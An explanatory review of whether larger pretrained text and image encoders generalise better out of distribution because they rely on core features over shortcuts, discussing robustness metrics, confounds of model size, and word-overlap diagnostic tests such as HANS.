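# Do larger pretrained encoders generalise better because they rely on the right input features?

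## The claim and what would test it

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that converts a text or an image into a list of numbers, called a representation. A small added layer then uses the representation to make a prediction. Encoders classify documents, pick out names, re-rank search results and find passages that match a query. Unlike chatbots and other generative models, they do not produce new text. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) call them "the workhorse of production NLP" (natural language processing) in *ModernELECTRA*.

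Larger encoders usually score higher on standard tests. One hypothesis is that they also handle unfamiliar data better because they rely on the right parts of the input, such as the animal in a photograph rather than the lawn behind it. This hypothesis combines several claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

### How an encoder works

The best-known text encoder is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built at Google. It first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts out as a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer the network computes, for every token, a set of attention weights: one positive number for each token in the text, all adding up to one. It then mixes information from the whole text in those proportions:

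new vector for token *i* = sum over all tokens *j* of (*a*ᵢⱼ × *v*ⱼ)

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, and *v*ⱼ is a vector computed from token *j*. Each layer computes several such mixtures in parallel, then passes the result through a small feed-forward network. Vision transformers, the corresponding encoders for images, do the same with square patches instead of tokens.

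A high attention weight does not show that a token affected the output. If *v*ⱼ is close to zero, or a later layer cancels its contribution, the token can have a high weight and little or no influence.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, BERT's developers picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. The text, about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, needed no human labels. In fine-tuning, a developer adds one new layer and continues training the whole network on labelled examples of a single task, such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. With *K* possible labels and vectors of length *H*, the new layer has only *K* × *H* weights. Probing, which takes less compute, freezes the encoder and trains only the added layer.

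"Larger" can mean more layers (depth), a longer vector for each token (width), or more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A BERT layer has roughly 12 × width² parameters, so doubling the width quadruples the parameters in the layers, while doubling the depth only doubles them. The vocabulary table adds 30,000 × width parameters. In the smallest BERT, that table accounts for about 3.8 million of the 4.4 million parameters, leaving very few for the layers.

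*Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019) released the small BERT models that many size comparisons use. More recent families reach about a billion parameters. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) trained the Ettin encoders, and *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder and derived two smaller ones from it.

| Encoder | Layers | Width | Parameters |
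|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | 4.4 million |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 11.3 million |
| Ettin, smallest | 7 | 256 | 17 million |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 29.1 million |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 41.7 million |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 110 million |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 340 million |
| Ettin, largest | 28 | 1,792 | 1 billion |
| UltraBERT's parent model | 24 | 2,048 | 1.3 billion |

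Most pretrained text encoders have fewer than a billion parameters, according to *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), though *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions earlier BERT-like models with 1.5 and 3.9 billion. On ordinary tests, the gains from added size shrink well before a billion. Shtopko and colleagues calculate that each doubling of the Ettin encoders between 17 and 68 million parameters adds about four points on GLUE, a collection of English language tasks, while the step from 400 million to 1 billion adds 0.8.

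### Core features, shortcuts and scores

GLUE mostly measures in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a source that differs in some way, such as another genre of writing or another hospital's scanner.

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the correct label wherever the task arises. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the example of a photo collection in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The shape of the animal is the core feature and the setting is the shortcut. A cat on a lawn is a counterexample, meaning a training example in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label.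 Counterexamples can be very scarce. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

The simplest measure of how badly a model travels is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = in-distribution accuracy − OOD accuracy

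Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained BERT-base on transcribed telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81.4% on other telephone calls, 80.8% on face-to-face conversations and 82.3% on letters. The gap, which is the telephone score minus the score on the other source, is 0.6 points for conversations and −0.9 for letters. A small gap does not guarantee that a model is good, since a model that scores 55% everywhere has a gap of zero.

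Worst-group accuracy looks inside the test set. Each group *g* is a combination of a label and a value of the spurious feature, for instance "cat, outdoors":

accuracy(*g*) = correct predictions in *g* ÷ number of examples in *g*

worst-group accuracy = the smallest accuracy(*g*) over all groups

Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of test images. A model that uses only the background is right on every matched image and wrong on every mismatched one, so it scores 95%. A model that uses only the object and is right 90% of the time on any background scores five points lower. If half the images are mismatched, as in the Waterbirds test set that *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes, the background model drops to 50% while the object model stays at 90%. The table adds a model that uses both kinds of evidence, which is probably closer to what real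 encoders do.

| Model | Matched images | Mismatched images | Test with 5% mismatched | Test with 50% mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Object only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixture | 97% | 60% | 95.2% | 78.5% |

The background model scores higher when fewer than 10% of the test images are mismatched, and lower when more are. The standard test also can't separate the mixture from the pure shortcut, because they score within a fifth of a point of each other. Worst-group accuracy separates all three models, at 0%, 90% and 60%, assuming each does equally well on both labels.

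*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) treats high worst-group accuracy as a sign that a model relies less on the spurious attribute. But a larger model can score higher without relying on that attribute any less. If a small encoder and a large one both use only the object, and the small one recognises it 80% of the time and the large one 90%, worst-group accuracy is ten points higher for the large encoder although neither uses the background. The difference between accuracy on images with matched and mismatched backgrounds is a better guide to reliance. It is zero for both of these encoders and 100 points for a model that uses only the background and always recognises it.

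### Three claims in one

The proposition that larger encoders generalise better because they rely on the right features breaks down as follows:

1. The accuracy claim: larger encoders are more accurate out of distribution.
2. The reliance claim: larger encoders depend more on core features and less on shortcuts.
3. The causal claim: the greater dependence on core features is what makes them more accurate out of distribution.

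The accuracy claim is the easiest to test. It requires fine-tuning encoders of several sizes on the same data and testing them on data from other distributions. The conclusion can depend on whether we measure raw out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy or the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. If a larger encoder gains three points both in and out of distribution, the accuracy claim holds but the gap is unchanged. Many studies therefore report effective robustness, which is how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds the level predicted from its in-distribution accuracy, given the trend across ordinary models.

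Testing the reliance claim requires data in which the shortcut and the core feature suggest different answers. Ordinary OOD data are not enough, because nobody knows whether the shortcut still holds in them. Worst-group tests meet this requirement, as does HANS, a test set introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) that includes sentence pairs whose shared words suggest the wrong answer. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each word or image patch contributed to a prediction, measure reliance more directly, but their results are more disputable. Good average performance does not settle the question either. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found conditions under which larger models make more errors on minority groups while their average error improves.

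Larger encoders could both generalise better and rely more on the right features without the second causing the first, because models fail on new data for more than one reason. For example, an encoder might be fine-tuned on daytime photographs of cats indoors and dogs outdoors, then tested on photographs taken at night, with the cats still indoors and the dogs still outdoors. A larger encoder may do better on the night photographs because its pretraining included more dark pictures. It may also depend less on the setting, as measured by a separate test. But the setting still predicts the label at night, so lower reliance on it cannot easily explain the gain.

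Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this separation in practice, although they compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch, not large models with small ones. They altered images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When the test images were upside down or had a random colour tint that was absent from training, pretrained vision transformers showed substantial effective robustness. When tint was correlated with the label in the training images but not in the test images, the advantage was close to zero. Pretraining helped the models extrapolate to new kinds of image but did little to stop them relying on a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. Increasing model size could well help more with the first problem than the second.

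Testing the causal claim requires an intervention. A researcher can hold the encoder's size fixed, change how much it relies on core features, and see whether OOD accuracy changes too. A better test would make a small and a large encoder rely on core features equally. If the large encoder then loses its lead in OOD accuracy, reliance on core features explains that lead.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, carried out an intervention of the fixed-size kind on a sentiment classifier. Their training objective added a penalty whenever an attribution score disagreed with the words that people had marked as evidence:

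total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty on the attention weights of the top layer, average OOD scores improved slightly, from 91.0 to 93.1 on one set of film reviews and from 91.2 to 91.9 on another. Agreement between attention and the marked words more than doubled on the original kind of data, from 35.6 to 78.6. That looks like a vindication of the causal claim. Yet attribution methods outside the penalty registered little or no change, one of them moving from 58.5 to 58.4. The network had altered its top-layer attention and gone on using much the same words.

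When Ferreira and colleagues instead kept the penalty low for a measure that combines attention across all layers, several other methods did show a large shift towards the marked words. OOD scores then fell, for example from 91.2 to 89.2 on the second set of film reviews. In-distribution scores also fell, from 94.4 to 91.1, so the constraint seems to have damaged the classifier generally. The experiment used one encoder of one size, and the words that people mark are only a rough stand-in for core features. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer the cause of an OOD gain from more sensible-looking attributions.

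### What else changes along with size

Even the accuracy claim is harder to test than it sounds, because encoders of different sizes rarely differ in size alone.

Pretraining data is the most obvious confound. RoBERTa-large has about as many parameters as BERT-large, and Hendrycks and colleagues found it more robust. One of the largest differences between them is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more text. Anyone who compares BERT-base with RoBERTa-large will therefore attribute some of the effect of data to size. Newer training recipes can also outweigh size. Park and colleagues report a GLUE score of 89.5 for an encoder with 152 million parameters, against 88.9 for a RoBERTa with 355 million. But their small encoder also learned from the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder, so it is not a pure example of a small model.

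Larger encoders are often deliberately trained for longer. The Icelandic encoders in *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) all received 80 tokens of training text per parameter, so a model ten times as large gets ten times as much training. The developers repeated this at 160 tokens per parameter for every size except the largest, 1 billion parameters. The length of fine-tuning also matters. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) observed that models pretrained on larger datasets show effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lose it by the time training converges. Two encoders could therefore differ in robustness only because their fine-tuning stopped at different stages.

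Model families differ in architecture and pretraining task. BERT predicts hidden tokens, while DeBERTaV3 detects tokens that another network has replaced. Among base-size models, Shtopko and colleagues cite GLUE scores of 88.1 for DeBERTaV3 and 84.7 for BERT, but on a retrieval benchmark DeBERTaV3 scores 20.2 and BERT 38.9. The Ettin encoders avoid much of this variation because Weller and colleagues trained them all, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same general recipe. Some settings, including the learning rate, still vary with size.

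Results also depend on luck, because a random seed sets the starting weights of the layer added for fine-tuning and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same BERT 100 times. In-distribution accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on sentence pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. A comparison with one run per model size could produce almost any result on such a test. Larger models may be worse in this respect. Over 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each model on a small paraphrase task, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found a standard deviation in test error of 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Devlin and colleagues had already met this problem on small datasets, where they restarted the fine-tuning of BERT-large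 several times and kept the best run. That is sensible in practice, but it gives the larger model more chances at a good score.

The evaluation method can even reverse the effect of model size. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026) trained modern versions of BERT and tested them by probing. The average GLUE score fell from 67.4 at 239 million parameters to 64.6 at 1.21 billion, although larger models were better at predicting the hidden tokens. They attribute the drop to the last layers specialising in recovering tokens, which makes the final representation less useful to a simple classifier. Unlike fine-tuning, which can change those layers, probing leaves them fixed.

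## Accuracy on naturally shifted data as encoders grow

A researcher can test the accuracy claim by fine-tuning a small and a large encoder on one kind of text and testing both on another. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with seven English datasets. They split restaurant reviews by cuisine, product reviews by product type, news questions by outlet, and sentence pairs by genre. They also trained on short film reviews by critics (SST-2) and tested on long ones by ordinary viewers (IMDb), and vice versa. These shifts are natural in that nobody planted a shortcut in the data.

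### BERT-base against BERT-large

The results list both sizes of BERT for 22 pairs of training and test sources. BERT-large scores higher on the unfamiliar source in 15 pairs, but going by the published figures, its generalisation gap is wider than the smaller model's in 13 and narrower in only six. The table shows a selection of these results. The two rows on sentence similarity give correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the other rows give percentages of correct answers.

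| Trained on → tested on | BERT-base, in | BERT-base, OOD | BERT-large, in | BERT-large, OOD | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' film reviews → viewers' reviews | 91.9 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 88.3 | +0.9 |
| CNN questions → Daily Mail questions | 53.2 | 46.7 | 67.2 | 59.8 | +0.9 |
| Telephone calls → letters | 81.4 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 85.1 | −0.2 |
| Similarity: video captions → image captions | 92.4 | 85.8 | 93.9 | 86.8 | +0.5 |
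| Similarity: headlines → news paraphrases | 87.0 | 69.9 | 88.3 | 63.6 | +7.6 |
| Chinese → American restaurants | 90.4 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 91.8 | −2.6 |
| Japanese → Chinese restaurants | 92.2 | 91.4 | 93.4 | 90.8 | +1.8 |

On the news questions, BERT-large is 13 points better on the unfamiliar outlet, the Daily Mail, and 14 points better on the familiar one, so it is the better choice for Daily Mail questions even though its gap between the two outlets is wider. Hendrycks and colleagues judged robustness by this gap and concluded that larger models are not necessarily more robust. They found the same for ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses one set of weights in all its layers. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) cites the Hendrycks paper as evidence that larger pretrained models consistently improve OOD performance. Both readings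 have some support, because the first concerns the gap and the second concerns accuracy on the shifted data, but "consistently" is too strong for an improvement in 15 cases out of 22.

Some of these comparisons deserve little weight because the differences between cuisines are mostly a point or two, in both directions. DistilBERT, a smaller encoder trained to imitate BERT, beats BERT-base on ten of the twelve cross-cuisine tests. On the telephone data it does worse than BERT-base throughout, and it loses 1.9 points when it moves to letters, where BERT-base gains 0.9. These results give little support to the claims that shrinking an encoder always hurts its robustness or that enlarging one always helps.

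### Accuracy beyond what the familiar data predict

Effective robustness separates a general improvement from a specific gain on unfamiliar data. It is the difference between a model's OOD accuracy and the value that the trend line for ordinary models predicts. Suppose that on some pair of datasets this line is

expected OOD accuracy = 1.5 × in-distribution accuracy − 55

A small encoder that scores 80% in distribution should then score 65% out of distribution, and a large one that scores 90% should score 80%. If both do exactly that, the large encoder has higher out-of-distribution accuracy and a smaller gap (10 points instead of 15), but both have an effective robustness of zero. If the large encoder instead scored 84% out of distribution, its effective robustness would be 4 points.

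Besides the transformers, Hendrycks and colleagues trained seven older kinds of model on critics' film reviews, including one that only counts words. A straight line fitted to those seven gives a rough expected accuracy on viewers' reviews of 0.885 × in-distribution accuracy + 3.9.

| Encoder | Critics' reviews | Viewers' reviews | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 85.2 | +2.3 |
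| BERT-large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 86.7 | +1.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6 | 92.8 | 88.5 | +4.3 |

All three encoders do better than the line predicts. The larger BERT has no advantage over the smaller one here, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on a larger corpus, does. The line is a rough guide, since one of the seven older models is more than three points from it and all seven score lower than BERT on the familiar reviews. The 0.7-point difference between the two BERTs is therefore well within the error.

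If larger encoders stopped relying on shortcuts that fail on new data, their OOD accuracy should rise faster than their in-distribution accuracy predicts. If it rises only as much as predicted, the encoders may simply be better at the task. But effective robustness can't rule out reliance on shortcuts, because a shortcut that holds in both datasets would not change the measure, however much an encoder relied on it.

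### Individual examples and random seeds

Average accuracy can rise even as accuracy on some examples falls. Zhong and colleagues looked for such losses in MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that includes the telephone data above, using five sizes of BERT from BERT-mini to BERT-large. A single run of each size is little help in finding them, because results on individual examples also vary between runs of the same size. In one comparison, BERT-large was right where BERT-base was wrong on 7% of examples, and wrong where BERT-base was right on 4.5%. But two copies of BERT-base with different fine-tuning seeds also disagreed on about 8% of examples, though their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points.

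Zhong and colleagues therefore pretrained each size ten times and fine-tuned each of the results five times, which gave them 50 models per size. The accuracy on an example is the share of these models that classify it correctly. To estimate the noise, they also formed two mixed groups, each half small models and half large ones. Any difference between the mixed groups is due to chance, so they could subtract it:

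share of examples that get worse ≥ share with a large drop from small to large − share with an equally large drop between mixed groups

A stricter version of the test merged the five fine-tuning runs of each pretrained model into one prediction. From BERT-mini to BERT-large, accuracy fell by at least 40 percentage points on 4.22% of the examples, compared with 0.35% for the mixed groups. The larger model therefore really does worse on at least 3.9% of examples, even though its overall accuracy is ten points higher. From BERT-base to BERT-large, the lower bound is 1.2%.

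Labelling errors account for some of this. Zhong and colleagues took the MNLI examples that BERT-mini almost always gets right and BERT-large almost always gets wrong, and judged 66% of the labels to be correct, compared with 86% among other examples. They found no pattern in the correctly labelled examples from this group. These examples also come from the same distribution as the training data. The result therefore shows that larger encoders are not better on every input, but it doesn't show whether the inputs on which they do worse are the counterexamples that would reveal a shortcut.

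In the same experiment, as BERT grows from mini to large, the variance due to the pretraining seed falls from 0.017 to 0.007, while the variance due to the fine-tuning seed rises from 0.036 to 0.043. Little of this variance shows up in overall accuracy, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3 points at every size.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why this apparent stability is little evidence of how a model will perform on unfamiliar data. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which one it produces depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models may use different features, and the differences appear only when the data change.

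They distinguish underspecification, in which the training data permit a good solution and several bad ones, from a real conflict between the training data and the intended use. In one example of such a conflict, a classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The most accurate model on those data has to use the ink, because it carries information about the diagnosis that the picture of the skin may lack. Retraining with another seed will not help, and a larger encoder would presumably learn to use the ink as well.

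To detect the problem, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models while changing only the seed or a similarly arbitrary setting, then ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not. In all four areas they tested (image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records), models that performed equally well on held-out data diverged on the stress tests. The spread that McCoy, Min and Linzen found between seeds is an extreme case. Natural shifts probably produce smaller differences between seeds, but a table with one score for BERT-base and one for BERT-large still compares single runs without showing how much each model's score varies.

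### Larger image encoders

Hendrycks and colleagues contrasted their result with computer vision, where earlier work had found that larger models do narrow the gap. Later studies of image encoders mostly support the accuracy claim, with conditions. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Vision Models on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that improving OOD accuracy took a larger model and a larger pretraining dataset together. They also found that low learning rates during fine-tuning were critical, and that some changes that raise in-distribution accuracy lower OOD accuracy. The result of comparing encoder sizes can therefore depend on the fine-tuning settings and the amount of pretraining data.

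Larger encoders need more data, which may explain part of the pattern in text. BERT-large, which gained little on unfamiliar reviews, was pretrained on the same corpus as BERT-base, while RoBERTa-large was pretrained on more text. That much text is hard to find in small languages. *Beyond IceBERT* reports having about 9 billion distinct tokens for its Icelandic encoders, so the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on the same text almost nine times.

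Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of model size in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained image models, from 3 million to 600 million parameters, on five datasets, using more than 120,000 hours of GPU time. In one dataset, PACS, the models learned to recognise seven kinds of object in cartoons, photographs and sketches, and were then tested on works of art. In another, they learned from tissue images from some hospitals and were tested on images from a different hospital.

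OOD accuracy rose with size in almost every family of models. On PACS, each doubling of the parameter count cut the error by roughly the same number of percentage points. The choice of model also mattered far more than the choice of training method. The table shows results for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with and without the best algorithm designed for OOD generalisation, and for a larger vision transformer with ordinary training.

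| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, best algorithm | Larger vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1 | 89.1 | 96.7 |
| VLCS | 76.4 | 77.5 | 82.2 |
| OfficeHome | 62.7 | 64.7 | 87.4 |
| DomainNet | 58.4 | 59.5 | 77.8 |

Not all of that improvement comes from size, because the transformers also have a different architecture and were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images. The trend within families is better evidence of the effect of size, but Naganuma and colleagues report it as raw accuracy. Across their experiments, in-distribution accuracy correlated strongly with OOD accuracy when it was high enough. Many of the larger models may therefore have improved on OOD data only as much as their in-distribution accuracy predicts, without gaining effective robustness.

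Some models that developers had tuned heavily for ImageNet were exceptions. EfficientNets, whose design came from an automated search for high validation accuracy, did worse on unfamiliar images than their ImageNet scores would suggest. Some newer training recipes for ResNets raised ImageNet accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy after fine-tuning. Naganuma and colleagues left models pretrained on billions of web images out of their main comparison because such collections may contain pictures much like the test images. This problem generally makes it harder to compare ever larger pretrained encoders, since fewer test sets are really out of distribution as the pretraining data grow.

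They also found that larger models were better calibrated on unfamiliar images, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy. A model that is 90% confident about a batch of images and gets 80% of them right is off by 10 points. Earlier theoretical work linked calibration across several domains at once to learning invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. Naganuma and colleagues therefore infer that larger models generalise better partly because they learn such features.

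In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues tested whether multi-domain calibration is useful in practice. They measured calibration error on a held-out domain, which doesn't show that a model is calibrated in every domain simultaneously. Their results were inconsistent, with better calibration going with lower out-of-distribution error on OfficeHome but higher error on DomainNet. Calibration is therefore indirect evidence and can't replace measuring which features a model uses.

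Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and evaluated them on 172 pairs of in-distribution and OOD datasets. Their main finding is that the line on which effective robustness depends fits only some pairs well. On pairs such as clip art and sketches, accuracy on one dataset predicted accuracy on the other well. On other pairs, models with almost identical in-distribution scores had very different OOD scores, or all models failed on the OOD data whatever their in-distribution score. For photographs of wild animals from two camera locations, there was no clear relation between the two accuracies. Higher in-distribution accuracy did not systematically go with lower OOD accuracy on any of the 172 pairs.

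They take the last point as evidence against the worry that more accurate models overfit to spurious features. That seems reasonable for ordinary datasets, and they add that such trade-offs may still exist in adversarially chosen test sets. However, a model could rely heavily on shortcuts and still do well on average across many natural shifts if the shortcuts fail in only a few cases. Worst-group tests measure accuracy on those cases.

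The study compared one model from each of nine architectures, so it can't isolate the effect of size. But it confirms that OOD accuracy and the gap can rank models differently. DeiT, a vision transformer, had the lowest average OOD error, at 36.4%, with a gap of 26.3 points. ViT-B had a higher OOD error of 38.4% despite more pretraining data, but its gap was slightly smaller, at 25.9 points.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, separated the effect of parameter count from that of depth. They trained 64 image networks and attached a simple classifier to each layer to find which layer's representation worked best on other datasets. In 39 of the networks, the best layer came well before the end, and accuracy fell by more than a fifth in the later layers. The ratio of parameters to training images had only a minor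 effect on this drop, while excessive depth made it somewhat worse. More classes, sharper images and random alterations of the training images each made the drop smaller.

Most of those networks were trained on 100 ImageNet classes or fewer. When Harun and colleagues examined networks pretrained on the full 1,000 classes, only ResNet-50 showed the effect. They also trained the added classifiers on the new datasets, so their experiment measures how useful a representation is for those datasets. This is a less demanding test than applying an unchanged classifier to unfamiliar images. Still, the experiment gives a reason to expect different results from two encoders with the same number of parameters but different shapes.

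### Whether the gains level off in text

Work on text encoders revived in 2024 with ModernBERT, and several families now come in more than two sizes. The usual claim that their quality levels off with size is based on in-distribution scores, such as the Ettin encoders' GLUE results that Shtopko and colleagues cite. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced ModernBERT, noted that many people regard GLUE as saturated by the best models.

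The Ettin encoders' results look different on retrieval, where a model finds the passages that answer a query. Weller and colleagues followed the ModernBERT procedure, which fine-tunes each encoder on MS MARCO, a large set of web searches, then tests it on other collections. Most of this evaluation is therefore out of distribution.

| Ettin encoder | GLUE | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.2 | 35.6 |
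| 32 million | 83.5 | 39.7 |
| 68 million | 87.2 | 43.1 |
| 150 million | 88.9 | 45.7 |
| 400 million | 90.8 | 48.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.6 | 50.1 |

From 17 to 68 million parameters, both scores rise by about eight points. From 68 million to 1 billion, GLUE rises by 4.4 points and retrieval by 7.0. Both improve more slowly at larger sizes, but retrieval slows less. GLUE scores have less room to rise because they are already close to 100, and the two scales are not equivalent. Subtracting one column from the other doesn't give a generalisation gap. Measuring that gap would require each encoder's score on held-out MS MARCO queries and a way to account for the difficulty of the other collections.

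In the work that led to UltraBERT, Park and colleagues also report saturation, but with respect to the amount of training text. They trained encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens. GLUE scores stopped improving after one or two trillion, although the models kept getting better at predicting hidden tokens. Scores on BEIR, a set of retrieval tasks from many fields, had levelled off by the first measurement, at 275 billion tokens. Increasing model size still improved scores. The table shows the models they pretrained from scratch, with 15% or 50% of the tokens hidden.

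| Parameters | GLUE, 15% hidden | BEIR, 15% hidden | GLUE, 50% hidden | BEIR, 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 88.9 | 43.8 | 87.5 | 45.0 |
| 380 million | 90.2 | 46.0 | 89.6 | 47.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 91.8 | 47.4 | 90.7 | 48.3 |

BEIR is mostly an out-of-distribution test here too, because the encoders learned retrieval from MS MARCO. Every increase in size raised both scores. But hiding half the tokens in pretraining, instead of the standard 15%, brought the 380-million-parameter encoder to 47.2 on BEIR, almost level with the 1.3-billion-parameter encoder trained at 15%, so the change helped about as much as tripling the model's size.

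The pretraining task can matter even more. DeBERTaV3-large scores 25.6 on BEIR, about five points above DeBERTaV3-base but far below BERT-base. Shtopko and colleagues attribute this weakness to DeBERTaV3's pretraining task, detecting replaced tokens, which does not require the last layer to retain each token's identity.

### New sentence structures

A larger version of the same encoder can also do worse. Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, compared base and large versions of four encoders on SLOG, which tests whether a system can analyse sentence structures absent from its training data. SLOG is a constructed benchmark rather than a natural shift, but this is one of the few recent comparisons with many repeated runs. The training data contain no relative clauses or questions with words such as "who" or "what". The 17,000 test sentences include both,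 along with clauses nested more deeply than in training.

Wei froze each encoder and trained only a small component on top. This component compresses the encoder's vector for each content word into one of 32 codes, then uses the code to choose one of 26 grammatical types. Fixed rules combine the types into a full analysis of who did what to whom. A sentence counts as correct only if every relation in it is right, so one wrong type can make the whole sentence count as wrong. The scores below are averages over ten seeds, with standard deviations.

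| Encoder family | Base | Large | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | 75.1 ± 5.4 | 90.7 ± 4.9 | +15.6 |
| RoBERTa | 73.9 ± 7.4 | 76.9 ± 3.8 | +3.0 |
| ELECTRA | 77.3 ± 4.0 | 69.9 ± 6.4 | −7.4 |
| ModernBERT | 79.9 ± 3.7 | 69.8 ± 5.4 | −10.1 |

With ten runs each, the standard error of these differences is between two and three points. The gain for RoBERTa could be chance, but the gain for DeBERTaV3 and the loss for ModernBERT are too large to be explained by the random seeds for the added component. Because the encoders stayed frozen, the runs do not measure how much the results would vary with another pretraining run.

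Wei attributes the losses to the compression step, which reduces vectors of length 1,024 to 32 codes and may work poorly with the representations of some large models. That is plausible, but every configuration used the same 32 codes, so the comparison doesn't test it. DeBERTaV3-large also has vectors of length 1,024, and it did very well. Wei hypothesises that it succeeded because DeBERTa's attention, which handles a word's content and position separately, makes information about position easier to extract. DeBERTaV3-base has the same kind of attention but scored slightly below BERT-base's 75.9, so the design alone can't account for the benefit of size.

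Another possible cause is that the last layers are over-specialised, which is how Dervishi, Videau and LeCun explained their probing results. Fine-tuning the whole encoder, or probing an earlier layer, would help to distinguish a large model that lacks the relevant information from one whose final layer only makes that information hard to extract.

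## Tests built to expose word-overlap shortcuts

Diagnostic test sets, unlike natural shifts, are designed to include examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. For text encoders, the best comparisons of model sizes on such test sets concern word overlap, the shortcut of judging that two texts agree because they contain the same words.

### Natural language inference and HANS

In natural language inference, a classifier predicts whether one sentence, the premise, entails (guarantees the truth of) another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", but a classifier that relies on word overlap will predict entailment because the two sentences contain the same words.

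Word overlap predicts entailment well in MNLI, the usual training set. McCoy and colleagues searched its roughly 393,000 training pairs for those in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261, so the shortcut is right for 89% of them. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can get those right by learning a second shortcut about negation. That leaves at most 128 pairs, about one training example in 3,000, that require attention to sentence structure.

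HANS covers three versions of the shortcut:

| Shortcut | Assumption | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

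McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each of the three versions of the shortcut, five in which it gives the right label and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, because a classifier could otherwise reject "The book read the student" without using the premise. HANS has two equally common labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a classifier that always predicts "entailment" scores 50%.

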